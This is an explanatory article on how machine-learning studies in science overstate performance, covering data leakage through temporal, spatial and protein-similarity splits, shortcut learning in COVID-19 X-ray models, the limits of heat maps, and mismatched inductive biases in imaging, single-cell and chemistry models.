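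In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues put EEG caps on ten watermelons, recorded each for over an hour, and labelled the recordings as if they had shown the watermelons the 40 image classes in blocks. A simple network identified the assigned class with 89% accuracy. The team also imitated experiments on emotion and on which of two speakers a listener attends to, where each label covers several blocks. Accuracy was 89% and 83% under a random split, but fell to chance (25% and 50%) when each block was kept entirely within either the training set or the test set. In human recordings, they found that every frequency band carried enough information about time to support high accuracy, so filtering does not reliably fix the problem. The watermelon results show that timing alone can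 produce such scores, but they do not show that human EEG lacks information about the picture. Xu and colleagues cite other studies that decode images without relying on timing.

No split within one person's data could have fixed the 2017 dataset, because each class had only one block. Researchers have to shuffle the classes when they record, or at least repeat each class in several separate blocks. The pattern of errors can help readers spot the problem afterwards. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a dataset in which people wrote one letter per block. The decoder mostly confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not only letters written with similar hand movements. That would make sense if the experimenters had recorded the letters in alphabetical order.

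### Neighbouring points on a map

Ecologists map the biomass of tropical forests (the weight of living trees per hectare) by training models on plots where people have measured the trees, then predicting biomass elsewhere from satellite images and climate data. Two widely used maps had good test scores but show opposite patterns in central Africa. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, suspected that the scores were misleading. They fitted a random forest with 36 satellite and environmental variables to measurements of 11.8 million trees, grouped into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. The problem of splitting data into training and test cases is the same for a random forest as for a deep network.

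Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation gave an $R^2$ of 0.53, so the model explained about half the variation in biomass. But biomass is correlated over distances of up to about 120 km, so almost every test square had similar squares nearby in the training set. When the team then divided the squares into 44 geographical clusters and held out whole clusters, $R^2$ fell to 0.14. The typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, compared with 82 for predicting the average biomass everywhere.

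A model that used only each square's coordinates did about as well as the one with 36 variables. Those variables were distinctive enough to predict a square's location to within about 25 km, so the model could work out roughly where a square was and copy the biomass of its neighbours. Checking the model's errors for spatial patterns, as ecologists often do, did not reveal this problem.

### Proteins of the same family

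Drug designers want to predict binding affinity, or how tightly a small molecule attaches to a protein. Researchers usually train models on the PDBbind database and test them on the CASF benchmark. *ATOM3D* (2020) noted that every protein in CASF is at least 90% identical to several training proteins.

Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared pairs of protein and ligand by the shape of the protein, the chemistry of the ligand and its position in the protein. They found that 49% of the test pairs had a close match in the training data, usually with a similar affinity. They then wrote a program that involves no learning and predicts a pair's affinity by averaging the affinities of the five most similar training pairs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured values, which was competitive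 with some published deep networks. Looking up similar ligands and ignoring the protein worked almost as well (0.71).

The team removed the training pairs that resembled test pairs and many near-duplicates within the training data, together about 12% of the total. When retrained on the remaining data, Pafnucy, a well-known network that had performed very well on the benchmark, fell almost to the level of the lookup program. A newer network, GenScore, lost much less. The team could retrain only these two published models, mostly because other groups had not released enough code or data, so it is uncertain how large the effect is across the field. The lookup program fell only from 0.72 to 0.65, which suggests that weaker similarities still help, or that some ligands bind tightly to many proteins. Graber and colleagues also present their own network, which keeps its high score when trained on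 the cleaned data.

### Matching the split to the claim

All these studies went wrong by dividing individual records between the training and test sets when the claim was about something larger. Researchers can avoid this error by deciding which new cases the model is supposed to handle and choosing test cases that are new in the same way.

| The model should work for | Keep together on one side of the split | Type of split |
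|---|---|---|
| New patients | All records from a patient | Grouped |
| New regions | All points in an area, with a gap around it | Spatially blocked |
| Later years | Everything after a cut-off date, for testing | Forward in time |
| New protein families | All proteins above a chosen similarity | Grouped by similarity |

For a grouped split, the team assigns each patient to the training, validation or test set, then puts all of that patient's scans in that set. If the training and validation sets share patients, the team will choose whichever version of the network is best at recognising patients. Scikit-learn's GroupKFold keeps each patient's scans together in cross-validation if the data include a column identifying the patient.

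In a spatially blocked split, the blocks should be wider than the distance over which points resemble each other. Points at the edge of a block still have close neighbours outside it, so researchers can also drop training points within a buffer around the test data. The right width depends on the data. Ploton and colleagues needed more than 100 km, while *LiDAR-based reference aboveground biomass maps for tropical forests* uses a 100-metre buffer for much finer maps, where only weak correlation between plots was expected.

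In a forward-in-time split, a model trains on data up to 2022 and is tested on 2023, for example, then trains on data up to 2023 and is tested on 2024. Roth found that random splits raised AUC by 0.023 on average in datasets with a genuine time order, and by almost nothing where the data did not change over time. The same idea works for molecules. In *Leak Proof PDBBind*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) reorganised the affinity data by similarity and added a test set of structures deposited since 2020. The two precautions complement each other because a structure deposited later may not contain a new kind of protein.

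A split can fix one kind of dependence and leave another: grouping by patient, for example, still leaves the same hospital on both sides.

### When a blocked split is too strict

Wadoux and colleagues objected in 2021 that spatial cross-validation can make a map look less accurate than it is. Suppose foresters have spread their plots so evenly that every point on the map is within 5 km of one. Holding out blocks 150 km wide tests the model much farther from its training plots than anyone will use it. A block may also contain the only mountain forest in the data. The model is then tested on a type of forest missing from its training data, although the final version will have trained on it.

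The objection applies when the model is meant to extrapolate beyond known cases rather than interpolate between them. When Ploton and colleagues left no buffer around the test squares, $R^2$ was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and to almost zero beyond 100 km. Each figure is correct for predictions at that distance. Their plots form dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, so much of the map is extrapolation, and the score from the random split is far too high for those areas. If the plots were evenly spread, the random split would give a more accurate score. A good score for interpolation would still not show that satellites can measure biomass, since coordinates alone did equally well.

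Mapmakers can avoid choosing between the two by reporting accuracy at each distance, as Ploton and colleagues did, or by measuring new plots at randomly chosen places across the whole map.

Interpolation is a reasonable goal in some other fields too. A chemist modifying a known drug for a well-studied protein will have similar drug-protein pairs in the training data, so removing them all makes the test too hard. A seizure detector can be built for one patient if doctors have already labelled enough of that patient's recordings, but it should be tested on later recordings, not on shuffled segments of the same ones. Interpolation is not a reasonable goal in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, because a patient whose diagnosis is already in the training data does not need the model.

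## Shortcuts: predicting from the wrong signal

A pattern that runs through a whole dataset can mislead even a team that splits its data perfectly. In the hospital example, nurses used a portable machine for the sickest patients, and it left traces on their scans. Those traces are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the study's data but is not part of the phenomenon studied.

These traces are on a new patient's scan before anyone makes a diagnosis, so they are not leakage in the usual sense, but Kapoor and Narayanan's broader definition of leakage covers many shortcuts.

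Shortcuts usually arise from confounding, but they are harder to deal with than confounding in an ordinary regression. An epidemiologist who studies smoking and heart disease knows that age affects both, records it, and adjusts for it. A network trained on raw pixels can detect the scanner, the ward or the patient's sex, even if nobody recorded them. Researchers can't adjust for a variable if they don't know that the images reveal it.

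### Why networks learn shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the positions. Judging by shape would also have worked on the original pictures, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on a random split of the data cannot distinguish these three rules, because they give the same answer for every picture in the dataset.

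Training rewards any feature that lowers the loss, and it tends to favour simple ones. Suppose the last layer of a network computes a probability $p$ of disease from features $x_j$ with weights $w_j$. With the usual loss for classification, the gradient for each weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = (p - y)\,x_j,$$

where $y$ is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. Early in training, $p$ is about 0.5, so the error $p - y$ for an ill patient is −0.5. If the network finds a bright marker in the corner of the scan that raises $p$ to 0.99, the error shrinks to −0.01. Every other feature, including the faint haze in the lungs that a radiologist would look for, then gets a push 50 times weaker. Geirhos and colleagues note that this loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They also warn that larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts.

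### The COVID-19 models

In 2020, researchers rushed to build models that would detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans, or predict how ill a patient would become. For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) searched for papers and preprints from January to early October 2020. They found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after a first screening, and reviewed the 62 that passed a quality check, which mainly assessed documentation. They concluded that none of the models had potential clinical use.

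The review's 2020 preprint, which includes 61 papers, gives detailed reasons for the verdict. Roberts and colleagues judged 54 of the papers to have a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the risk for the other seven was unclear. Of the 37 deep-learning papers, 29 had not tested their model on data from another source. No paper combined a reproducible description, sound methods and enough external testing. The verdict does not cover the papers that failed the quality check, because Roberts and colleagues excluded most of them for poor documentation and did not assess their models.

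Many teams took their COVID-19 patients from one public collection and everybody else from another. In 16 of the 61 papers, the comparison group came from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a network could score well by telling children from adults. The papers often didn't mention the children's ages. Roberts and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs from the X-rays. Their models could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92, and predicted COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

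*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt a typical model to see what it had learned. The researchers combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. They never divided one patient's images between the training and test data, so the errors described in the previous section do not explain their results.

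DeGrave and colleagues found an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources as the training data, but 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The model therefore lost about half of its advantage over guessing. They had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts because it all came from one region. But a model trained on the Spanish images did no better, and its AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on the other dataset.

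The team then used heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that technicians place on X-rays to mark left and right, arrows copied from journal figures, the image edges and the position of the shoulders. To confirm that the letters mattered, the team swapped them between one positive and one negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about even. Only 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The positive image's odds fell, although the network still classified it as positive.

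DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of disease. This estimate is rough, because an AUC does not divide neatly into parts. But they did test other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models generalised no better, and results did not improve when Spanish patients were counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the scan.

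### Recognising the hospital

Two years before the pandemic, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how such a shortcut works. They trained a network to identify the source of a chest X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of test images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a network could use the source of an image to help predict pneumonia.

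Pneumonia was so much more common in the Mount Sinai images than in the NIH images that recognising the hospital is almost enough to predict it. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which ignores the images' content. Their pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined data, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where knowing the hospital doesn't help.

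They then ran an experiment that let them control the shortcut. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the rates at the two hospitals varied. They tested each network on new patients from the same two hospitals and on patients from a third source, in Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
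|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks clearly scored higher on their own test sets the more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis. In Indiana, the networks trained on unequal pneumonia rates across hospitals all did worse than the one trained on balanced rates, though these figures are imprecise because the Indiana dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

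Removing the obvious marks would not have solved the problem. The network did use a metal token that technicians placed in the corner of the image, but on average 36 of 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Using images from only one hospital would not have been safe either. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one department's images with black and white reversed, which Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

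### Classifying blank backgrounds

People can miss some shortcuts even when they look for them. Since 2008, the computer scientist Lior Shamir has tested whether algorithms can classify images using only the parts that contain nothing of interest. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an experiment on a face recognition dataset. The researchers trained a network only on patches of 20 × 20 pixels from the top left corner of each photograph, where no face was visible. The network named the right person 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% for guessing.

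Shamir (2023), in *Systematic biases in machine learning and their impact on astronomy research*, reports a similar test on chest X-rays from a COVID-19 study. Accuracy was 67% with the whole X-ray and 62% with only a blank corner of it, compared with 25% for guessing. Data Science Central's *Things to watch out for when using deep learning* offers a likely explanation for the face results. Photographers took all of a person's pictures in one session, so small differences in lighting, camera position or sensor temperature identified the session. The EEG study that recorded each class of picture in one block had the same problem.

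These tests show that a dataset contains a shortcut, so a high score on it is ambiguous, but they do not show that a network trained on whole images uses the shortcut. The gap between 62% and 67% also does not measure what the lungs contribute, because the whole-image network may have relied on both the lungs and the background.

The latest results of this kind are harder to interpret. Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report accuracies of up to 93% using small patches cut from the images in 13 cancer datasets. They treat any accuracy above chance as a sign of bias, but in BreakHis, a collection of breast tissue images, chance is about 69% rather than 50%, because that is the share of images that show cancer. Patches from the middle of a tissue image may also contain real signs of disease. BreakHis has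 7,909 images from only 82 patients, so unless each patient's images were all kept in either the training set or the test set, a network could have recognised the patient.

Outside medicine, a shortcut can distort a scientific conclusion. Shamir describes networks that sorted galaxies into spiral and elliptical types. When the spirals in the training set came from one part of the sky and the ellipticals from another, the networks classified a significantly different share of the same test galaxies as spirals. An astronomer comparing regions of the sky could mistake this for a real difference between them.

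### Checking for shortcuts

A team can look for shortcuts at several points, and no single check covers them all.

1. Train on the background alone. The team crops a region with no relevant content from every image, keeps the labels and the split, and trains a new network. It should compare the accuracy with the share of the largest class. If the images have no blank area, Erukude and colleagues suggest applying filters to whole images and retraining, since the filters affect the visible content and the hidden traces differently.
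2. Mask the object. The team covers the lungs in the test images and runs the finished network on them. This tests the network itself, whereas retraining on backgrounds tests the dataset. The shape of the mask can give away information, such as the size of the patient's chest, so a plain rectangle is safer than an exact outline. The team can also keep the object and replace the background. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) applied both methods to 32 networks and found that the more powerful ones could classify some images from the background alone that weaker ones could not.
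3. Predict the site from the image. The team trains a network to name the hospital, scanner or ward, then compares how common the disease is at each. A recognisable site is a danger only if the rates differ. The same approach works for other suspected features. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that respond only to sharpness or contrast. They could separate COVID-19 patients from others in a popular dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.
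4. Match the groups on collection details. Ill and healthy patients should come from the same hospitals and machines and have similar ages. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution supply both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians help to list possible confounders. Matching by source is impossible afterwards if all the positive cases came from one source and all the negative ones from another.
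5. Test on data gathered differently. A new hospital is the usual choice. Roberts and colleagues also suggest running COVID-19 detectors on X-rays taken before the pandemic, where every positive result must be wrong.

A model can do well at other hospitals and still rely on a shortcut, if the shortcut is the same everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might then do well at every hospital in a retrospective test but miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

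### What heat maps can and cannot show

Many papers offer heat maps as evidence that a network looks in the right place. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which gives pixel $i$ of an image $x$ the score

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

$f$ is the network's output and $x'$ is a reference image, here a training image of a patient without COVID-19. The method blends the reference into the patient's image, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1, and measures how sensitive the output is to pixel $i$ at each stage. It multiplies this sensitivity by the difference in the pixel's brightness between the two images, then averages over many blends and references to get the pixel's score. The scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the output for this patient and the average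 output for the references.

For tables, a common way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its column and record how far the model's test score falls. A column of drugs that doctors prescribe after the diagnosis would get a high importance score. A low score is less informative, because if two columns carry the same information, the model may do nearly as well when only one of them is shuffled.

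Both kinds of score describe what the model's output or performance depends on, but neither can show whether that dependence reflects the disease. A heat map also shows only where the network is sensitive, not what it detects there. A network that tells children from adults by their ribcages would produce a map centred on the chest, where a radiologist would also look. A network that tells two collections of images apart by their sharpness might produce the same map. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux found that the heat maps agreed with the areas radiologists had marked as important, but further tests still revealed bias in the dataset.

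Some heat maps do not even describe the network reliably. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and checks whether the map changes. The second compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same cannot explain what the network learned. Simple gradient maps passed, but some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation, gave nearly the same picture after the upper layers had become random. Their maps looked convincing largely because they traced the edges of objects in the image, as an edge detector does without any training.

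Passing these checks shows only that a map depends on the trained network, which may still have learned a shortcut. Yet reviewers still treat plausible maps as a reason to trust a model. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a 2025 review, credits imaging models with "excellent interpretability" because they highlight lesions, and says this gives clinicians reliable support. Roberts and colleagues recommend heat maps as a necessary consideration before clinical use, and DeGrave and colleagues go further, calling explanation methods a prerequisite.

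The work of DeGrave and colleagues is a good case for using heat maps to find possible shortcuts. Nobody can test every feature of an X-ray, and the team used the maps to pick out the letters and the shoulders. But the evidence that these features mattered came from editing the images and measuring the change in the model's output. Even if the maps had highlighted only the lungs, the team would still have needed images from the other hospitals to find out whether the model worked.

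### When the network's reasons do not matter

Researchers do not always need to know how a network reaches its answers. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) draws the same distinction between discovery and justification as Scorzato, and argues that an opaque network is a problem mainly when scientists treat its output as a finding in itself.

In Duede's example, mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then used importance scores to pick out three of the geometric quantities and formed a conjecture from them, which they later revised to prove a theorem. If the network had relied on some quirk of the sample of knots, they would have wasted time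 on a conjecture they couldn't prove, but they would not have published a false theorem.

A COVID-19 detector has no such protection, because its output is the diagnosis. A second test also protects against shortcuts only if it is independent. If a team checks a network's proposed drugs with another model trained on the same data, instead of in a laboratory, both models may share the shortcut. Even a good laboratory test covers only the drugs the network proposes, so a shortcut can still cause researchers to miss drugs that would have worked.

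## Models built for other kinds of data

Computer scientists developed the most popular networks for photographs and text. A domain researcher who downloads one also gets its inductive biases, the assumptions about data built into its design. Unlike a shortcut, an inductive bias that does not suit the data usually lowers the network's score.

### Three assumptions that suit photographs

Many image networks consist mainly of convolutions. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of pixels, often 3 × 3, and uses the same weights $w$ wherever the window is:

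$$y_{i,j} = \sum_{c}\sum_{a=-1}^{1}\sum_{b=-1}^{1} w_{c,a,b}\;x_{c,\,i+a,\,j+b}.$$

Here $c$ runs over the channels, which in a photograph are red, green and blue. Each output feature needs only 27 weights, whereas connecting a single output to every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image would take 150,528. This reduction depends on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

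Both work well for photographs, where one pixel reveals almost nothing. But the channels of a scientific image can be chemical measurements. An infrared microscope records how strongly tissue absorbs light at several wavelengths. This absorption depends on the protein, fat and nucleic acid in the tissue, so a single pixel can be informative. Position along the spectrum also matters, because peaks of the same shape can indicate protein at one wavelength and fat at another.

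Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images or versions with shifted colours, under their original labels. It assumes that the change $T$ does not alter the label $y$ of an image $x$, so that $p(y \mid T(x)) = p(y \mid x)$. This holds for a mirrored photo of a cat, but a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, which is a rare anomaly in real patients, and makes disease in the left lung appear in the right. A slice of tissue has no left or right, so flipping a microscope image of it is harmless, but shifting the image's colours is harmful if they are chemical measurements.

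In transfer learning, a team takes a network already trained on a large collection of images, usually the million or so photographs in ImageNet, and continues training it on its own images (fine-tuning). This assumes that the simple features in the early layers, such as edges, are useful for the new images too. Most photographs have one large subject, whereas a doctor grading a retinal image looks for tiny red dots.

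### Do photographs help with medical images?

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues tested the last assumption in *Transfusion* (2019), using about 200,000 retinal images. They trained standard ImageNet networks and much smaller ones to detect diabetic eye disease, both from scratch and after pretraining on photographs.

| Network | Parameters | AUC, all images: scratch / pretrained | AUC, 5,000 images: scratch / pretrained |
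|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (standard) | 23.6 million | 0.964 / 0.967 | 0.922 / 0.946 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 0.962 / 0.962 | 0.936 / 0.939 |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 million | 0.958 / 0.958 | not reported |

Pretraining made little difference when the networks were trained on all the images. With only 5,000 images, it helped ResNet50 considerably, but a network about a third of the size did nearly as well without pretraining. Much of the benefit therefore came from compensating for a network that was too large for the data. On chest X-rays, pretraining helped with some conditions and not others. A comparison of the layers before and after fine-tuning showed that the networks reused features learned from photographs mostly in the lowest two layers.

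Other results are more favourable to transfer. *HistoTransfer* (2021) reports that Ke and colleagues found a significant boost from ImageNet pretraining on chest X-rays. According to *Transfer Learning for Retinal Vascular Disease Detection* (2022), later experiments with up to 300 million photographs and networks of up to 380 million parameters showed that transfer helps when both are large. Pretraining can also reduce computation even where it does not improve accuracy. *Interpretable and synergistic deep learning for visual explanation and statistical estimations* (2020) cites a study of satellite images in which pretraining matched training from scratch with 30% less computation.

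Pretraining on photographs is therefore a sensible default for a team with a few thousand images. Choosing the network with the best ImageNet score is harder to defend, because Raghu et al. and Ke et al. both found that this score did not predict performance on medical images.

### The same tissue in infrared and in colour

A mismatch did little harm in those studies, but *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it did much more. The team scanned 51 slices of prostate tissue from 14 patients with an infrared microscope at ten wavelengths. The scan does not damage the tissue, so they could stain the same slices with the dyes that pathologists use, photograph them in ordinary colour and align the two sets of images. They cut both sets into 9,639 matching tiles and trained a ResNet50 from scratch on each set to detect tumours. They never divided a patient's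 tiles between the training and test sets, and they averaged the results over 15 random splits.

The network classified 83.9% of the stained test tiles correctly but only 76.4% of the infrared ones. Since 69% of all tiles had no tumour, calling every tile healthy would have scored almost as well as the infrared network.

Poor infrared data could have explained the gap, so the team trained another network to turn infrared images into imitation stained ones. A ResNet50 trained on the imitations reached 83.2%. The only information the translation network had about a test tile was its infrared scan, so the scans must contain enough information for that score. Translating stained images into infrared ones worked less well, which suggests that the infrared images contain more information than the stained ones.

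The team then removed spatial detail in steps, retraining the network each time, until each tile was a single average colour or spectrum. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points on stained tiles but by less than half a point on infrared tiles, so the infrared network did almost as well with one chemical reading per tile as with an image. It was also much worse than the network trained on stained tiles at finding tumours that filled only a small part of a tile, because averaging dilutes their signal.

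Oh and colleagues blame simplicity bias, the same preference for simple patterns that leads networks to learn shortcuts. The average spectrum alone could classify 82.6% of the training tiles correctly, so the remaining errors did little to make the network learn the shapes of glands and cells. Colour alone is much less informative in stained tissue, so the network trained on it had to learn texture and shape as well. When the team trained networks on one wavelength at a time, those given the most informative wavelengths made the least use of fine detail.

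Nineteen standard remedies, including newer architectures and extra weight on misclassified tiles, raised accuracy by between 0.1 and 4.0 points, but none matched the accuracy achieved with stained images. Many of these methods discourage a network from relying on colour, which is often a shortcut in photographs, but in infrared images the "colour" is real evidence of disease. Adding small random shifts to the channels gained 3.3 points, but larger shifts made the network worse. Compressing the ten channels to three did not help, so the number of channels was not the problem. The team closed the gap only by using the imitation stained images, and reached 84.7% by combining them with the infrared ones. Making the imitations requires real stained slides from which to learn the translation.

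The infrared score, with an AUC of 0.83, would not have looked suspicious on its own. A team with only infrared scans might well have published it and concluded that infrared light reveals a modest amount about prostate cancer. This team could detect the failure only because it had a second set of images of the same tissue.

The size of the gap is uncertain because each test set had only about four patients and the 95% confidence intervals of the two accuracies overlap. The tumour labels also came from the stained slides, which may have favoured the stained network. The result of removing spatial detail is more secure because it compares infrared networks only with each other. Networks can still benefit from spatial context in infrared images, as a study of prostate tissue by O'Leary and colleagues found. That study labelled individual pixels instead of whole tiles, and Oh and colleagues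 suggest that the denser labels forced the networks to learn spatial patterns.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a network that suits its data may behave unpredictably on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but differ in other respects (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

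Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose the data show a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ fit perfectly. But in the standard epidemic model, the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 5%. More early case counts cannot show which pair is right, but a clinical study could, by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

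The data may leave a neural network's millions of parameters undecided in this way. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random numbers used to start fine-tuning. The copies' AUCs were similar on the standard test set but varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two copies with nearly the same calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. A similar test on skin diseases gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between copies more than chance would easily explain for one skin type (p = 0.03), but not for the other three tested.

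Here the outcome depends on chance, whereas a shortcut that every network learns from the same flawed data should make all the copies fail in the same way. A team that trains and publishes one network has only one of many possible models, and it cannot tell from the test score whether that model will work well with the next hospital's camera.

### Treating cells as sentences

Biologists increasingly start from foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large datasets for reuse in many tasks. Geneformer and scGPT, each trained on data from roughly 30 million human cells, are designed like language models. They treat a cell somewhat like a sentence and its genes like words, and learn by predicting hidden genes or activity levels. Unlike words in a sentence, genes in a cell have no natural order, so Geneformer ranks them by activity.

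*Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) tested whether both models, used zero-shot (without further training), grouped cells of the same type together. On most of the datasets, both did worse than two established methods, and worse than keeping only the 2,000 genes whose activity varied most. They did not do consistently better on datasets used in their pretraining. The comparison somewhat favours the two established methods, because the researchers fitted those to each dataset. Pretraining had some benefit, since pretrained versions of scGPT had a higher median score than an untrained copy.

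Later results are also mixed. Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, ranked the genes within each cell and then used only linear methods. Their method scored 0.679 out of a perfect 1 at identifying cell types in the testes of one mammal from labelled cells of another, while the best foundation model scored 0.639. On human cell types, the foundation model TranscriptFormer scored higher, at 0.911 to 0.887.

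*Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (Chen, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and found that none was best overall. The study measured agreement with experts' labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best zero-shot score was 0.87 for the main cell types of the aortic wall, 0.47 for closely related immune cells and 0.13 for regions of the hippocampus. A little more pretraining on the immune cells raised one model's score from 0.47 to 0.68 and lowered another's from 0.21 to 0.14.

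A model that fails zero-shot may still work after fine-tuning. *Efficient Fine-Tuning of Single-Cell Foundation Models Enables Zero-Shot Molecular Perturbation Prediction* (2024) reports that naive use of these models gave disappointing results, but careful fine-tuning gave state-of-the-art predictions of how cells respond to new drugs. However, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models on eight tasks in *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* and found that the models did not consistently beat methods designed for each task. Biologists exploring unlabelled cells have the most reason for caution, because they have no labels for fine-tuning.

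### When the specialised design is wrong

A network designed for a particular field isn't always the safer choice, because the knowledge built into it can be wrong for the task. In *Off-the-shelf deep learning is not enough*, the materials scientists Vasudevan, Ziatdinov and colleagues (2020) recommend building physical knowledge into networks, but concede that leaving prior knowledge out can be better. AlphaZero, for example, mastered chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone.

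Many molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and the two forms of a drug can have very different effects. Some chemistry networks, such as DimeNet++, use only the distances between atoms and the angles between bonds, so rotating a molecule doesn't change the prediction. But as *Learning 3D Representations of Molecular Chirality with Invariance to Bond Rotations* (2021) explains, a reflection also preserves every distance and angle, so these networks can't properly tell the two forms apart. They can still predict a boiling point, which both forms share, but not the direction in which a molecule rotates polarised light, which is opposite for the two forms.

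DimeNet++ cannot distinguish a molecule from its mirror image, yet in one benchmark it identified handedness with 65.7% accuracy. Weaver and Lupo Pasini (2025), in *Chi-Geometry*, suspected that it was using other features that happened to correlate with handedness. On artificial structures they generated with random atoms and positions, its accuracy fell to chance. A simpler network without this restriction also did no better than chance, so removing a wrong assumption does not guarantee that a network will learn the right pattern. Building in the right assumption can work, as in *Cross-Chirality Generalization by Axial Vectors* (2026), which describes a network designed to represent handedness. It learned from natural peptides (short protein chains) and then designed mirror-image ones that worked in laboratory tests.

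AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules attached to them, can represent handedness but often gets it wrong on unusual molecules. Its published error rate for handedness is 4.4% on a standard benchmark, according to EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*. For mirror-image peptides, *Has AlphaFold 3 Solved the Protein Folding Problem for D-Peptides?* found an error rate of 51% over 3,255 experiments, and the program's confidence scores did not indicate the errors.

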